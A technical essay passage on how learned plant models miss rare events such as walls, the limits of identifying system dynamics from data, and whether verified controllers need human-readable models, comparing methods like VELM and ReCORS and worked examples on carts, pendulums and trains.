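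The usual acceptance test, which compares a program with randomly sampled runs, is a poor guide to which errors matter. Aguilar Martín ran 300 such tests, each with 40 runs, on several faulty models of the cart. A model with twice the true drag failed every test, although this error didn't worsen the planner's performance. A model without the wall at 8 metres passed 67 percent of the tests. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because the model without the wall is exactly right on every step where the cart doesn't touch the wall.

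*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* describes the same mismatch in games. Random play mostly covers common early positions, but a competent planner searches rare positions deep in the game.

The harm from this omission depends on the planner. Aguilar Martín also tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly narrows its search around the best candidates found so far. On the cart, it scored exactly the same with and without the wall in the model and never touched the wall, because its search rarely included plans that went that far. This protection is unreliable, because a search that misses a reward found only in the model can also miss a real one.

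### What language models infer from a few collisions

When the written description omitted the wall, the language models could learn of it only from collisions in their 40 recorded runs. With the wall at 8 metres, 20 of 40 independent sets of runs contained no collision, which is within sampling error of the predicted 63 percent. All 20 programs written from those sets left out the wall but passed the acceptance test, and the planner then drove into it.

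A better learning method would not have found the wall in those runs, because models with and without a wall fit them equally well. Plain linear regression on a data set without collisions also passed the test, even though its equation predicts motion through the wall.

When the data did contain a contact, the results depended on the shape of the obstacle. The cart's wall and a stop that limits a pendulum's swing can each be described by a single number. For these, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Two of the six failures were rules that worked only under limited conditions, and the acceptance test rejected both. One of them stopped the cart only within 15 centimetres of the wall and at speeds up to 2.5 metres per second. The other four failures had the correct stop for the pendulum but added a nonexistent one on its other side, which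 their recordings didn't cover.

A stop that exists only in the model may be more dangerous than a real stop the model leaves out. A proof tool could correctly prove that the pendulum in one of these programs never swings past −2 radians, although the real pendulum can.

The third system was a vehicle on a flat surface with two round patches that stop it on contact. The language models never found this rule in 156 attempts, all with data that included at least one contact. Some attempts used square patches, and others gave the language model extra guidance and three times as many revisions. The most common mistake was to replace the circle with a straight line, so the modelled vehicle stops everywhere beyond it.

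The data were often good enough to find the near patch's circle. An ordinary least-squares fit recovered its centre and radius to within 0.1 on 12 of 20 data sets, and on all 20 when the runs started from a ring around the patch. GPT-5.4, told only that the regions were circles, did not recover them from any of these data sets. When also given the centres, it found the exact radius in all 20 attempts. This suggests using language models to propose the form of a rule and numerical fitting to find its constants, as *VisualPatchWorld* does.

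The failures on the plane were at least easy to detect. In the main runs, the acceptance test rejected every program whose data included a contact with a patch. It accepted only four programs, all built from data that missed both patches.

The GPT runs date from July 2026. Aguilar Martín also ran small tests of other language models, using three data sets for each one-dimensional system. Qwen3-Coder-30B recovered none of the limits. Claude Sonnet recovered most of them, but it tended to assume a matching limit on the opposite side, and one program with an invented limit passed the acceptance test. Newer language models may well find the circle, since the data often contain the necessary information. If no run has touched the wall, however, even a better language model can only guess where it is, though its guess may be more accurate.

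### Why a jump can hide

Some errors can't stay hidden in a tiny region. Suppose neither the plant nor the model changes its prediction by more than $L$ per unit of distance between states and commands. This is the Lipschitz constant again. The difference between their predictions then changes by at most $2L$ per unit. If they differ by $\eta$ at one point, they still differ by at least $\eta - 2L\rho$ at a distance $\rho$ from it. The error therefore exceeds the test's tolerance $\varepsilon$ everywhere within the radius

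$$\frac{\eta - \varepsilon}{2L}$$

For the cart away from the wall, $L$ is 1.27. Leaving out the wall produces an error of 4.2, and the tolerance in one set of tests was 0.01, so the radius is $(4.2 - 0.01)/(2 \times 1.27) = 1.65$. If both the plant and the model were this smooth, an error of 4.2 at one point would mean a detectable error wherever the position, speed and command are each within 1.65 of their values at that point. Confining the detectable error to a radius of 0.01 would require an $L$ of about 210.

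No finite $L$ works at a wall, because the cart's speed jumps to zero on contact, however small the step that brings it there. A model can therefore be exact right up to the wall and still have a large error at it. The argument needs both the plant and the model to be smooth, so linear regression, which is smooth, could still miss the wall as completely as a program did.

For comparison, Aguilar Martín replaced the wall at 4 metres with a smooth stretch of extra drag and left it out of the model. Random runs revealed this omission 18 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the missing wall. At moderate strength, the extra drag did not worsen the planner's performance.

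If the plant and model are smooth, a clean test can also rule out some errors in states that no run visited. On the cart, 40 clean runs rule out an error of 4.2 with high confidence for any smooth plant and model with $L$ up to 5.77. But this holds only near the start, where random runs are common, and only 1.9 percent of the states and commands that the misled planner looked up in its model were in that region.

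Even a perfect recording may not determine a system's law outside the range it covers. *ODEFormer* (2023) summarises known mathematical results for systems with a single variable. One complete, noise-free trajectory can identify an analytic law, such as a polynomial, because the law's values on any interval determine it everywhere. But it is essentially impossible to identify a law that only has to be smooth, since it may change just beyond the recorded range.

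### Rare events and wrong terms

A model can also miss a rare event that is in the data, because most fitting methods minimise the average error. In one of Aguilar Martín's tests, 4 of 3,200 recorded steps were contacts with the wall. Linear regression on all 3,200 steps still predicted that the cart would go through the wall, and it became less accurate everywhere else. The language models' programs avoided this because they could include a separate rule for the wall.

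However, code doesn't guarantee a separate rule. *VisualPatchWorld* includes a task in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. The agent touches the wall between the rooms in only 21 of the 892 training steps. Three language models wrote 48 candidate programs for this task. None of the programs modeled the wall, and 43 sent the agent straight through when it pushed against the wall. The selected programs still completed about 94 percent of the tasks, so the omission barely affected the usual measure of success. If touching the wall were a safety violation, that measure would be badly misleading.

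Another task used a two-link arm whose elbow can bend only so far. Removing this limit from the program hardly changed its error on held-out data, because the elbow rarely reached the limit in the recordings. But planning success fell to 82.8 percent, because the plans included angles that the arm couldn't reach. Giving each kind of event equal weight can help. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, most contacts were with one part of the T. When revisions gave each face of the block equal weight, average success rose from 45.9 to 80 percent. This works only for events that are in the recordings and that someone has separated from the rest.

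Equations have a related weakness, since different terms can give almost identical values over a narrow range of data. Suppose drag slows a vehicle at a rate of $0.2v$ and all the recordings are at speeds between 9 and 11 metres per second. The formula $0.01v^2 + 1$ differs from the true drag by $0.01(v-10)^2$, which is at most 0.01 over that range. At 30 metres per second, the true drag is 6 m/s² but the formula gives 10, so a controller that relied on the formula would brake too late.

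Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, found such substitutions in simulated biological systems. In one, two predators feed on one prey, whose numbers $x_1$ follow

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1\,(0.2 - 0.118\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 - 0.2\,x_3)$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives four terms. SINDy instead returned

$$\dot{x}_1 = 0.119x_1^3 - 0.273x_1^2x_3$$

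which contains none of the four true terms and omits the predator $x_2$ altogether. The equation is short and easy to read, so nothing about its appearance would warn an engineer. Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan traced the errors to strong correlations between the missing terms and the ones that replaced them. They recommend recording a wider range of behaviour.

Noise makes these substitutions more likely. SINDy may then delete a true term and keep a false one, as *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) explains, and the risk is greatest when the true term has a small coefficient. Noise can also produce equations too long to read easily. In *AutoSINDy* (2026), standard SINDy with a large library described a damped pendulum using 187 mathematical operations, although the true equation needs four. In 116 of 160 runs on an oscillator, the symbolic-regression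 program PySR instead left out the linear term that pulls the system back towards the centre.

Failing to measure a variable can harm a model as much as noise does. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) tested SINDy on the Oregonator, a three-variable model of an oscillating chemical reaction. SINDy recovered the equations exactly when it had clean data on all three variables and the right candidate terms, but when one variable was hidden, its model no longer reproduced the oscillations.

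### Looking for what is missing

An easy precaution is to test a model on runs that weren't used to build it. With 40 runs for building and 40 more for testing, the probability that all 80 miss the wall at 8 metres is $(1-r)^{80}$, or about 40 percent. That is lower than the 63 percent for 40 runs, but it would be the same if all 80 runs were used for building.

Separate data help catch programs that fit their own recordings by accident. Aguilar Martín retested 650 programs that had passed on their own data, and 40 of them failed on fresh runs. Those 40 included all eight of the retested programs for the round patches. But three of the four programs with invented stops passed the fresh test, and 100 more runs didn't expose them either. Engineers could look for such stops by checking which lines of a program the recordings exercise. That check wouldn't reveal a missing wall, because the program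 has no line for it.

Deliberate experiments are much more efficient than random ones. At full power to the right, the cart reaches even the wall at 10 metres in about three seconds, so one run like this can replace more than a thousand random runs. Aguilar Martín recommends testing the places where the planner will go, which engineers can do without knowing where the wall is. A real cart would hit the wall in this experiment, so they would want to run it slowly.

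Choosing experiments automatically is harder. *VisualPatchWorld* tried a method that picks the five short experiments on which the candidate programs disagree most. Compared with choosing a program using only the existing recordings, this improved planning in 6 of 24 cases and made it worse in another 6. Five experiments may have been too few. The method can also miss the wall if every candidate program lacks it, because the programs then agree about what happens there.

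Computer scientists often search systematically for counterexamples instead of sampling. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a verifier looks for an input on which a program violates its specification, and the synthesiser uses that input to revise the program. If a complete verifier finds no counterexample, none exists, which random testing can't establish. But the verifier needs a correct specification to check the program against. A directed search will probably find the wall quickly if a detailed simulator contains it, but if only the real track does, every step of the search is a physical experiment.

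A planner can also correct itself while it runs. In another of Aguilar Martín's experiments, the planner compared each prediction with what happened and, after an error, discarded plans that crossed the place where the prediction had failed. On the cart and the pendulum, it was no longer misled after one contact at any of the 11 settings. On the plane, with the patches at their farthest, the vehicle still ended up stuck in 7 of 20 episodes. If the safety property forbids touching the wall, the contact that corrects the planner already violates it.

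### Keeping every model that fits

Engineers can keep every model that agrees with the data instead of choosing one. For some systems, a single experiment does not justify choosing. Suppose two pressure vessels leak at the same relative rate, so that their pressures above the outside air follow $\dot{p}_1 = -p_1$ and $\dot{p}_2 = -p_2$. If they start at 1 and 2, the second pressure is always twice the first, so the recording fits $\dot{p}_2 = -2p_1$ equally well. The two models disagree if only the second vessel is under pressure. It loses its pressure in one model and keeps it in the other, so anyone about to open that vessel needs to know which model is right.

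More recordings from the same starting pressures would not help. A single recording of this system also fits some other linear system, whatever the starting pressures. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) gives the exact condition for this, roughly that independent parts of a system change at the same rate.

For linear systems, it is possible to write down every model that remains. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, derive a formula for the whole set. For the two vessels it gives

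$$\dot{p}_1 = -(1+2b)\,p_1 + b\,p_2, \qquad \dot{p}_2 = -(2+2d)\,p_1 + d\,p_2$$

where $b$ and $d$ can be any numbers. The true system has $b = 0$ and $d = -1$. A second experiment with pressure only in the second vessel determines both, because the first vessel stays empty and the second loses pressure at the rate $p_2$.

In general, if the inputs are varied enough, models that fit the data equally well agree on the part of the system that the experiment can set in motion, but they can differ in any way outside it. Ulusarslan and colleagues tested SINDy and three other methods on 270 simulated systems with ten variables. Without noise, SINDy and two of the others recovered the part that the experiment could set in motion almost exactly, but errors remained in the rest. Such methods often give no sign that other models fit equally well.

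In another set of simulated systems, a single sufficiently varied experiment was enough to identify 27 percent of the systems when about a quarter of the variables started away from zero, and all of the systems when every variable did.

A list of the models that remain consistent with the data includes only models from the class considered. For the round patches, Aguilar Martín calculated which circles were consistent with each data set. In 6 of 20 sets, every such circle was within 0.1 of the true centre and radius, and starting the runs from a ring around the patch raised this to 18 of 20. But in all 20 sets, the data also allowed a different shape, a boundary stretched tightly around the observed contacts. Someone who assumes the patch is a circle can therefore be confident of its location without having shown that it is a circle.

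Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. If a patch stops the vehicle before it enters, no run can show what rule would apply inside. A model can be wrong about that rule without affecting any reachable state, as long as it correctly predicts the result of every attempt to enter.

If the recordings never show the cart beyond 5 metres, there could be a wall anywhere past that point. A safety proof that covers every possible wall position would hold only if the cart stayed within the 5 metres it has already explored. To let it go farther, engineers need information from another source, such as a map of the track or a sensor that can detect a wall before the cart reaches it.

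## Do engineers need an interpretable model to know what a controller ensures?

The main reason to want a plant model that people can read is that they can notice what it leaves out. Someone who knows that a track ends in a wall can tell that a model without the wall is incomplete, but only if they can see what the model contains. A verification program can process equations that would mean nothing to an engineer. People disagree about how much of the work such a program can do without someone reading the model.

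### What a reader can find in a plant model

Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, print a good model to practise on. Their program, VELM, learned it from simulated data on a cart with a pole balanced on top. In each step of 0.02 seconds, the cart's speed $\dot{x}$ and the pole's rate of turning $\dot{\theta}$ change to

$$\dot{x}^+ = \dot{x} + 0.019u - (0.001u\sin(0.999\theta) + 0.001)\sin\theta - 0.007\sin 2\theta$$

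$$\dot{\theta}^+ = \dot{\theta} - \big(0.029u + (0.001\dot{x} + 0.002\dot{\theta}^2 + 0.001\dot{\theta} - 0.02)\sin\theta\big)\cos\theta + 0.3\cos(\theta - 1.58)$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright and $u$ is the control action.

These equations are untidy, but an engineer can work through them. The last term represents gravity tipping the pole over, since a quarter turn is about 1.571 radians and $\cos(\theta - 1.58)$ is therefore almost equal to $\sin\theta$. Because the match isn't exact, an upright, motionless pole in the model gains about 0.003 radians per second toward one side in every step, whereas gravity would not push a real one to either side.

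The learned equation for the cart also omits a force. In the standard equations for this system, a swinging pole pulls on the cart with a force that grows with the square of $\dot{\theta}$, but the learned equation doesn't contain $\dot{\theta}$. The missing force hardly matters while the pole stays nearly upright and turns slowly. It would matter for a controller that swings the pole fast, and an engineer can see this without running the model.

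A neural network could have the same two faults and predict equally well. An engineer could find the faults by plotting the network's outputs, but would first have to think of the right plots.

Readable models also help when a proof fails. Suppose engineers compute the train's control envelope for a braking rate $B$, but the real brakes deliver only $b$. When the train last starts to brake, at speed $v$, the envelope guarantees at least $v^2/2B$ of track, and the train needs $v^2/2b$. It therefore overshoots by at most

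$$\frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{B}\right)$$

With $v = 21$, $b = 1.5$ and $B = 2$, this gives the overshoot of 36.75 metres from the earlier example. Engineers can also use it to find a repair. If the railway keeps 50 metres of track clear beyond the end point and trains never exceed 30 metres per second, brakes as weak as 1.64 m/s² are still acceptable. For weaker brakes, the engineers can assume a lower $B$ or extend the clear track. A verifier that treats the braking rate as a fixed number inside an opaque model would return only a state in which the train overshoots, and the engineers would have to work out why.

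Explicit equations also let engineers use control theory's established methods for analysing stability and robustness. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that these methods were made for explicit mathematical descriptions and are hard to transfer to systems that exist only as learned weights.

### Platzer's division of labour

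In *Intersymbolic AI*, Platzer (2024) argues for combining symbolic and subsymbolic AI. Symbolic AI, such as logic and planning, has parts that each have a meaning. In subsymbolic AI, such as neural networks, a weight means nothing on its own, although the whole network does something useful.

In his example, if rain makes the road wet and the road isn't wet, then it isn't raining. Logic guarantees this inference, but it can't determine from a camera image whether the road is wet. A neural network is much better at that. But if all the training photographs of rain were taken at night, the network may learn to detect darkness instead, and testing it on other photographs from the same collection won't reveal the mistake.

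Platzer would therefore use symbolic methods where correctness is crucial and people can define it, and learning where the desired behaviour is hard to write down. For a vehicle, engineers would describe the motion with equations, train a controller, and use a proof to restrict it to safe actions. In *On The Relationship of AI And Programs*, an interview with Kamburjan (2023), he said that the learned part is responsible for optimality and the symbolic part for safety. Shields and the VerSAILLE method follow this pattern. The plant model and the envelope consist of readable formulas, while the controller can stay opaque.

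The division is imperfect. Platzer warns that a car with an excessive safety net may learn to accelerate at full power all the time because the net will brake for it. He also acknowledges that somebody has to write the symbolic part by hand, and that people can interpret symbols "in principle" but not necessarily at the scale a real system requires.

His argument is convincing about what proofs need, since a proof tool can't do much with unexplained weights. It is less clear that the argument shows a need for human readers, because the tool applies the rules for "and" and "not" correctly whether or not a person follows the steps.

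### What a verifier needs

A verifier can use any set of possible next states, as long as it includes every state the plant could reach. The set can come from a textbook equation or a neural network, with an error margin around the prediction. The proof is valid in either case if the verifier can compute with the set and the margin is large enough. Engineers don't need to know how the network arrives at its predictions. Two recent methods, VELM and one based on conformal prediction, make opposite choices about the form of the model.

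VELM starts by running an untrained network on the real system without protection, because it has no model yet. It then uses symbolic regression to fit equations built from arithmetic, sines and cosines to the recorded steps. The largest prediction error in the data becomes the margin $\epsilon$. Next, VELM trains the network inside this model.

Verifying the network in every round would be too difficult, so VELM also builds a simpler controller that imitates it. This controller is a linear function of the state, with different coefficients at each time step, and it must pass a reachability analysis that covers the whole task. The network may then explore the real system as long as every predicted next state lies in the region verified for the simpler controller. Otherwise, the simpler controller takes over. VELM fits a new model when a real step falls outside the predicted range.

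Wang and Zhu say they use equations because control systems often obey them and because reachability analysis accumulates large errors when the plant model is a neural network. Neither reason depends on a person reading the equations, and no step in the loop requires it. VELM therefore supports the claim that models should be in a form that suits the verifier, which is weaker than the claim that they should be interpretable.

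In simulations of ten tasks, VELM had 99.7 percent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method with a neural plant model. VELM had almost no unsafe steps after the unprotected first round, and in most tasks it earned about as much reward as a learner with no safety restrictions. On the cart and pole, VELM's shield intervened 12 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for SPICE. But SPICE also simplifies its model to a linear one at each step and looks only five steps ahead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of equations.

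VELM's guarantee has the same form as Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for a world model that may be wrong. The system stays safe for $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$, where $\delta$ bounds the chance that a real step leaves the predicted range. The weak point is $\delta$, because VELM bases its margin on the largest error so far, which will not be large if the cart has never touched the wall.

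Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use a neural network as the plant model and do not try to interpret it. Their method, ReCORS, uses the network to predict a trajectory step by step from one known state, which avoids the errors that accumulate when whole sets of states are passed through the network. ReCORS compares such predictions with 1,000 recorded trajectories and uses conformal prediction to find a margin for each step, such that a new trajectory stays within all the margins with 90 percent probability. A starting state passes if no predicted state, widened by its margin, touches the unsafe set.

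Ma and colleagues check $N = 2{,}000$ new starting states in this way. If a share $\hat{p}$ of them passes, their theorem puts the probability of a safe run at

$$\left(\hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

or higher. Here $\alpha = 0.1$ is the chance that a trajectory leaves the margins, and $\delta$, now 0.05, is the chance that the 2,000 starting states were misleading. Even if every one of them passes, the result is only $0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 83 percent. Smaller values of $\alpha$ and $\delta$ would raise this ceiling, but they require more recorded trajectories.

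The theorem also assumes that the 90 percent applies to each starting state separately, whereas conformal prediction normally guarantees it only on average. With the average guarantee, adding the two failure probabilities instead of multiplying still gives a guarantee of about 87 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The experiments covered seven simulated settings. On the cart and pole, ReCORS gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five competing methods did so beyond 20 steps. Two competitors matched it on drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay in place.

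| | VELM | ReCORS |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Equations | Neural network |
| Source of the error margin | Largest error in the data so far | Ranked errors on 1,000 trajectories |
| What the program verifies | A simpler controller, which then restricts the network | The network's own predicted trajectories from sampled starting states |
| Guarantee | At least $(1-\delta)^t$ for $t$ steps, if $\delta$ is right | At most about 83 percent with the published settings, for a fixed number of steps |
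| Protection during training | A shield, after the first round | A penalty for unsafe predictions, but no shield |

Ma and colleagues did not test VELM, and the two methods were compared with different alternatives, so the results can't show which is safer. But they do show that a probabilistic guarantee over a limited time doesn't require a readable plant model. The neural model also scales to plants whose equations would be hard to find. One ReCORS task has 72 observed variables, which would give 67,525 polynomial terms up to degree three.

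Both methods get their error margins from data, so the margins are hard to justify in situations the data don't cover. ReCORS assumes that new trajectories resemble the recorded ones and that sensors observe the complete state. Engineers who claim that an error stays small in a state nobody has visited must give a reason, such as "the brakes don't depend on the track's position". That reason is much easier to give for a named term in an equation than for a network. This is probably the best argument for readable plant models, though it concerns the error margin rather than the proof.

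### Readable controllers

A readable controller is a separate goal. Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes is about the component that makes decisions, which in a vehicle is the controller. Rudin disputes that accuracy generally conflicts with interpretability, and proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

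*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that decision trees with a small linear controller at each leaf matched or beat large neural networks in every continuous-control task it tested, while using far fewer parameters.

*SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results. They use sparse regression twice, first to build a plant model for training a neural controller and then to replace that controller with a polynomial. For a cart that must swing a pole up and balance it, their plant model can't represent the true equations, but it was accurate enough to train a controller with about a hundredth of the usual experience. The polynomial has at most 55 coefficients, compared with the network's 4,674 parameters, and performed about as well.

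In another task, the controller rotates a cylinder in a flowing fluid to reduce drag. The network reduced drag by 8.7 percent and the polynomial by 3.7 percent. The network had learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in one direction and the other, which a smooth cubic polynomial can't imitate well. Even where the polynomial works, few people would learn much by reading its 55 coefficients, so its small size is more useful to a verifier than to a reader.

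Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, produce controllers that really are easy to read. A language model writes thousands of short programs, a simulator scores them, and the best ones go back into the prompt for further improvement. One run found this rule for swinging up a pendulum:

$$u = \begin{cases} 5\theta - 0.9\dot{\theta} & \text{if } |\theta| < 0.5 \\ \text{sgn}(\dot{\theta}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

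Away from the top, the controller pushes in whatever direction the pendulum is already moving, which adds energy until it swings up. Near the top, the controller switches to balancing it. A reader can also see that if the pendulum hangs perfectly still, $\dot{\theta}$ is zero, so the controller applies no force and the pendulum never moves. Any small disturbance would get it moving, and a one-line change to the program would fix the problem.

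Bosio and Mueller say interpretability should include being able to change a controller with a clear understanding of the consequences. To do this, an engineer also has to know the plant, because the best switching angle depends on the motor's strength and the pendulum's length.

The strongest evidence against trusting short formulas comes from *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023). Cyranka, Church and Lessard compared a deep neural network for the same kind of pendulum task with a formula from earlier research, and with formulas and a ten-neuron network that they derived from the deep one. They then changed how the simulator computed motion. Both versions of the simulator take steps of 0.05 seconds, but the training version updates the speed first and uses the new speed to update the position, while the other uses the old speed. The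 table shows the average scores, where zero is perfect.

| Controller | Training simulator | Changed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from earlier research | −150 | −703 |
| Their best formula in training | −165 | −659 |
| Network with ten neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

The formulas seemed almost as good as the deep network until the simulator changed. Cyranka and colleagues traced the drop in performance to persistent solutions, which are trajectories that never settle at the target. They proved that the pendulum can repeat the same motion forever under several of the formulas, and under one of them this can happen even in the simulator used for training. They found no stable repeating motion for the deep network on this task.

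In one of the worst cases, a formula scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps. That is $-1{,}000\pi^2$, the score for hanging straight down the whole time, which suggests the same trap as in Bosio and Mueller's program. A reader could have found it by substituting zero speed and the hanging position into the formula, which gives zero force. The repeating motions are much harder to see because they arise from the formula and the plant together.

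Results for the cart that swings up a pole are more mixed. In the training simulator, the formula's average penalty was about five times that of the deep network. But when the time step was halved, the deep network's worst trajectory scored −396,075 in one version of the simulator, compared with −11,204 for the formula. The formula had more bad trajectories on average, but its failures were easier to prove. Cyranka and colleagues could not prove the deep network's scores because the bounds on rounding error grew too wide in a network of that size.

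They conjecture that robustness increases with the number of parameters. Two small plants are not much evidence for such a general claim, and most of the formulas imitated a network. The study still shows that a short formula can be fragile, so engineers must verify a readable controller just as they would a neural one.

This also weakens Rudin's argument as applied to controllers. Rudin objects to stand-ins that explain a black box imperfectly, but a method like VerSAILLE proves something about the network itself, without a stand-in. Rudin's preference for interpretable models makes more sense when a network is too large to verify. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) observes that the growing complexity that made learned robot controllers capable also seems to limit how much confidence people can have in them. If a 55-coefficient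 polynomial is the only controller that a verifier can handle, engineers may reasonably accept some loss of performance to use it.

Imperfect stand-ins can still help engineers find bugs. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) recommends using them as scientific instruments for this purpose, with explicit uncertainties. An engineer can test each suspected flaw on the real network, so a flaw that turns out to be only in the stand-in just wastes a test.

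### Whether people find more faults

The case for readability is partly a claim about people, which experiments can test. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes a user study in which participants worked out what a driving controller would do when it was shown as a decision tree, a paragraph of text or a neural network. The researchers measured how accurate and fast the participants were and how interpretable they found each version. This tests whether people can predict a controller's output, which they can do without noticing that the output is dangerous.

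*ASQ-IT* (2023) studies a task closer to an engineer's. The researchers built faulty driving agents by joining two trained ones, so that a trigger, such as being in a particular lane below another car, switched control from one to the other. In one case, the second agent tried to hit other cars. Participants looked for the fault with a tool that let them query the agent's behaviour, and the researchers compared this tool with a fixed summary of the behaviour. The experiment compared two ways of examining a black box, so it can't show whether reading a model would have helped.

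*STL* (2023) examines whether people can understand the property a controller must satisfy, not the model. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements such as "reach the goal within ten seconds and stay out of this area". The researchers tested whether people, including some with no experience of formal logic, could use such formulas to judge whether a robot's plan was valid. They object that much of the literature calls these formulas interpretable but only constructs them automatically. Their question matters even to someone who accepts an opaque plant model, because every proof ends in a statement that a person has to understand.

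None of these experiments tested whether engineers notice when a plant model is missing something. A direct test could give one group equations for the cart without its wall, and another group a plotting tool and a neural network that makes the same predictions. Without such results, the claim that experts spot omissions in readable models rests on individual examples, like the force missing from the cart and pole.

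### What one proof establishes about a train

Suppose engineers have verified a network against the envelope for the simple train, with an acceleration $A$ of 1 m/s², a braking rate $B$ of 2 m/s² and a control cycle $T$ of 1 second. The table lists what they then know about the train. "Refuted" means that a controller can pass the check and still violate the statement.

| Statement | Verdict | Reason | Model required |
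|---|---|---|---|
| The train never passes the end point if the envelope uses its true $A$, $B$ and $T$ | Proved for all positive values | The invariant holds in every cycle | Checkable, with named parameters |
| If the brakes deliver only $b < B$, the overshoot is at most $\frac{v^2}{2}(\frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{B})$ | Proved for all positive values | Compares the track reserved with the track needed | Checkable, with named parameters |
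| The train never passes the end point with this envelope | Proved only if the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² | Harder braking only shortens the stop | Checkable |
| The same, with brakes of 1.5 m/s² | Refuted | From 20 m/s with 130.75 m left, it overshoots by 36.75 m | Checkable |
| The train never exceeds 40 m/s | Refuted | From rest with 2,000 m of track, the envelope lets it reach 41 m/s | Checkable |
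| The train eventually reaches the station | Refuted | A controller that always brakes passes the check | Checkable |
| The train never rolls backwards | Assumed | The plant model includes the condition $v \ge 0$ | Readable |
| The train stops before a car on a level crossing | Not addressed | The model has no variable for other vehicles | Readable |
| The train stops in time on wet leaves | Not addressed | $B$ is the same everywhere on the track | Readable |

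A program can produce every "proved" and "refuted" entry without anyone reading the model. Refuting a property requires less of the model than proving it. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, a search for violations that proves nothing if it finds none. Falsification only requires a model that engineers can run, although they should replay any violation on a better simulator before they blame the controller. A particular network may obey the 40 m/s limit even though the envelope doesn't enforce it, and engineers could verify that separately.

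The first two entries hold for all parameter values because the plant model has a symbol for the braking rate. A neural plant model trained on data from one train has no such symbol. Its developers could add the braking rate as an input and use data from many trains, and a verifier could then check a range of rates. An engineer would still have to know which input represents the braking rate and how to measure that rate on a real train.

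The entry about rolling backwards is the most misleading. A verifier will report "proved" for the claim that the train never rolls backwards, just as it does for the end point, but this proof only repeats the model's assumption that $v \ge 0$. A real train with failed brakes can roll backwards on a steep slope, and only someone who reads that condition will realise that the model excludes this case.

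No verifier can help with the last two entries, because the question can't be expressed in the model. An engineer can notice this without following every equation. A list of the model's state variables (position, speed and a clock) is enough to show that level crossings are missing, and a note that braking is constant along the track would prompt an engineer to ask about leaves on the rails. Engineers can write such a list even for a plant model that is otherwise unreadable, and it would give them much of the benefit of a readable one. It can't include assumptions that the model picked up in training without anyone knowing, such as a slight bias to one side in the motion of an upright pole.
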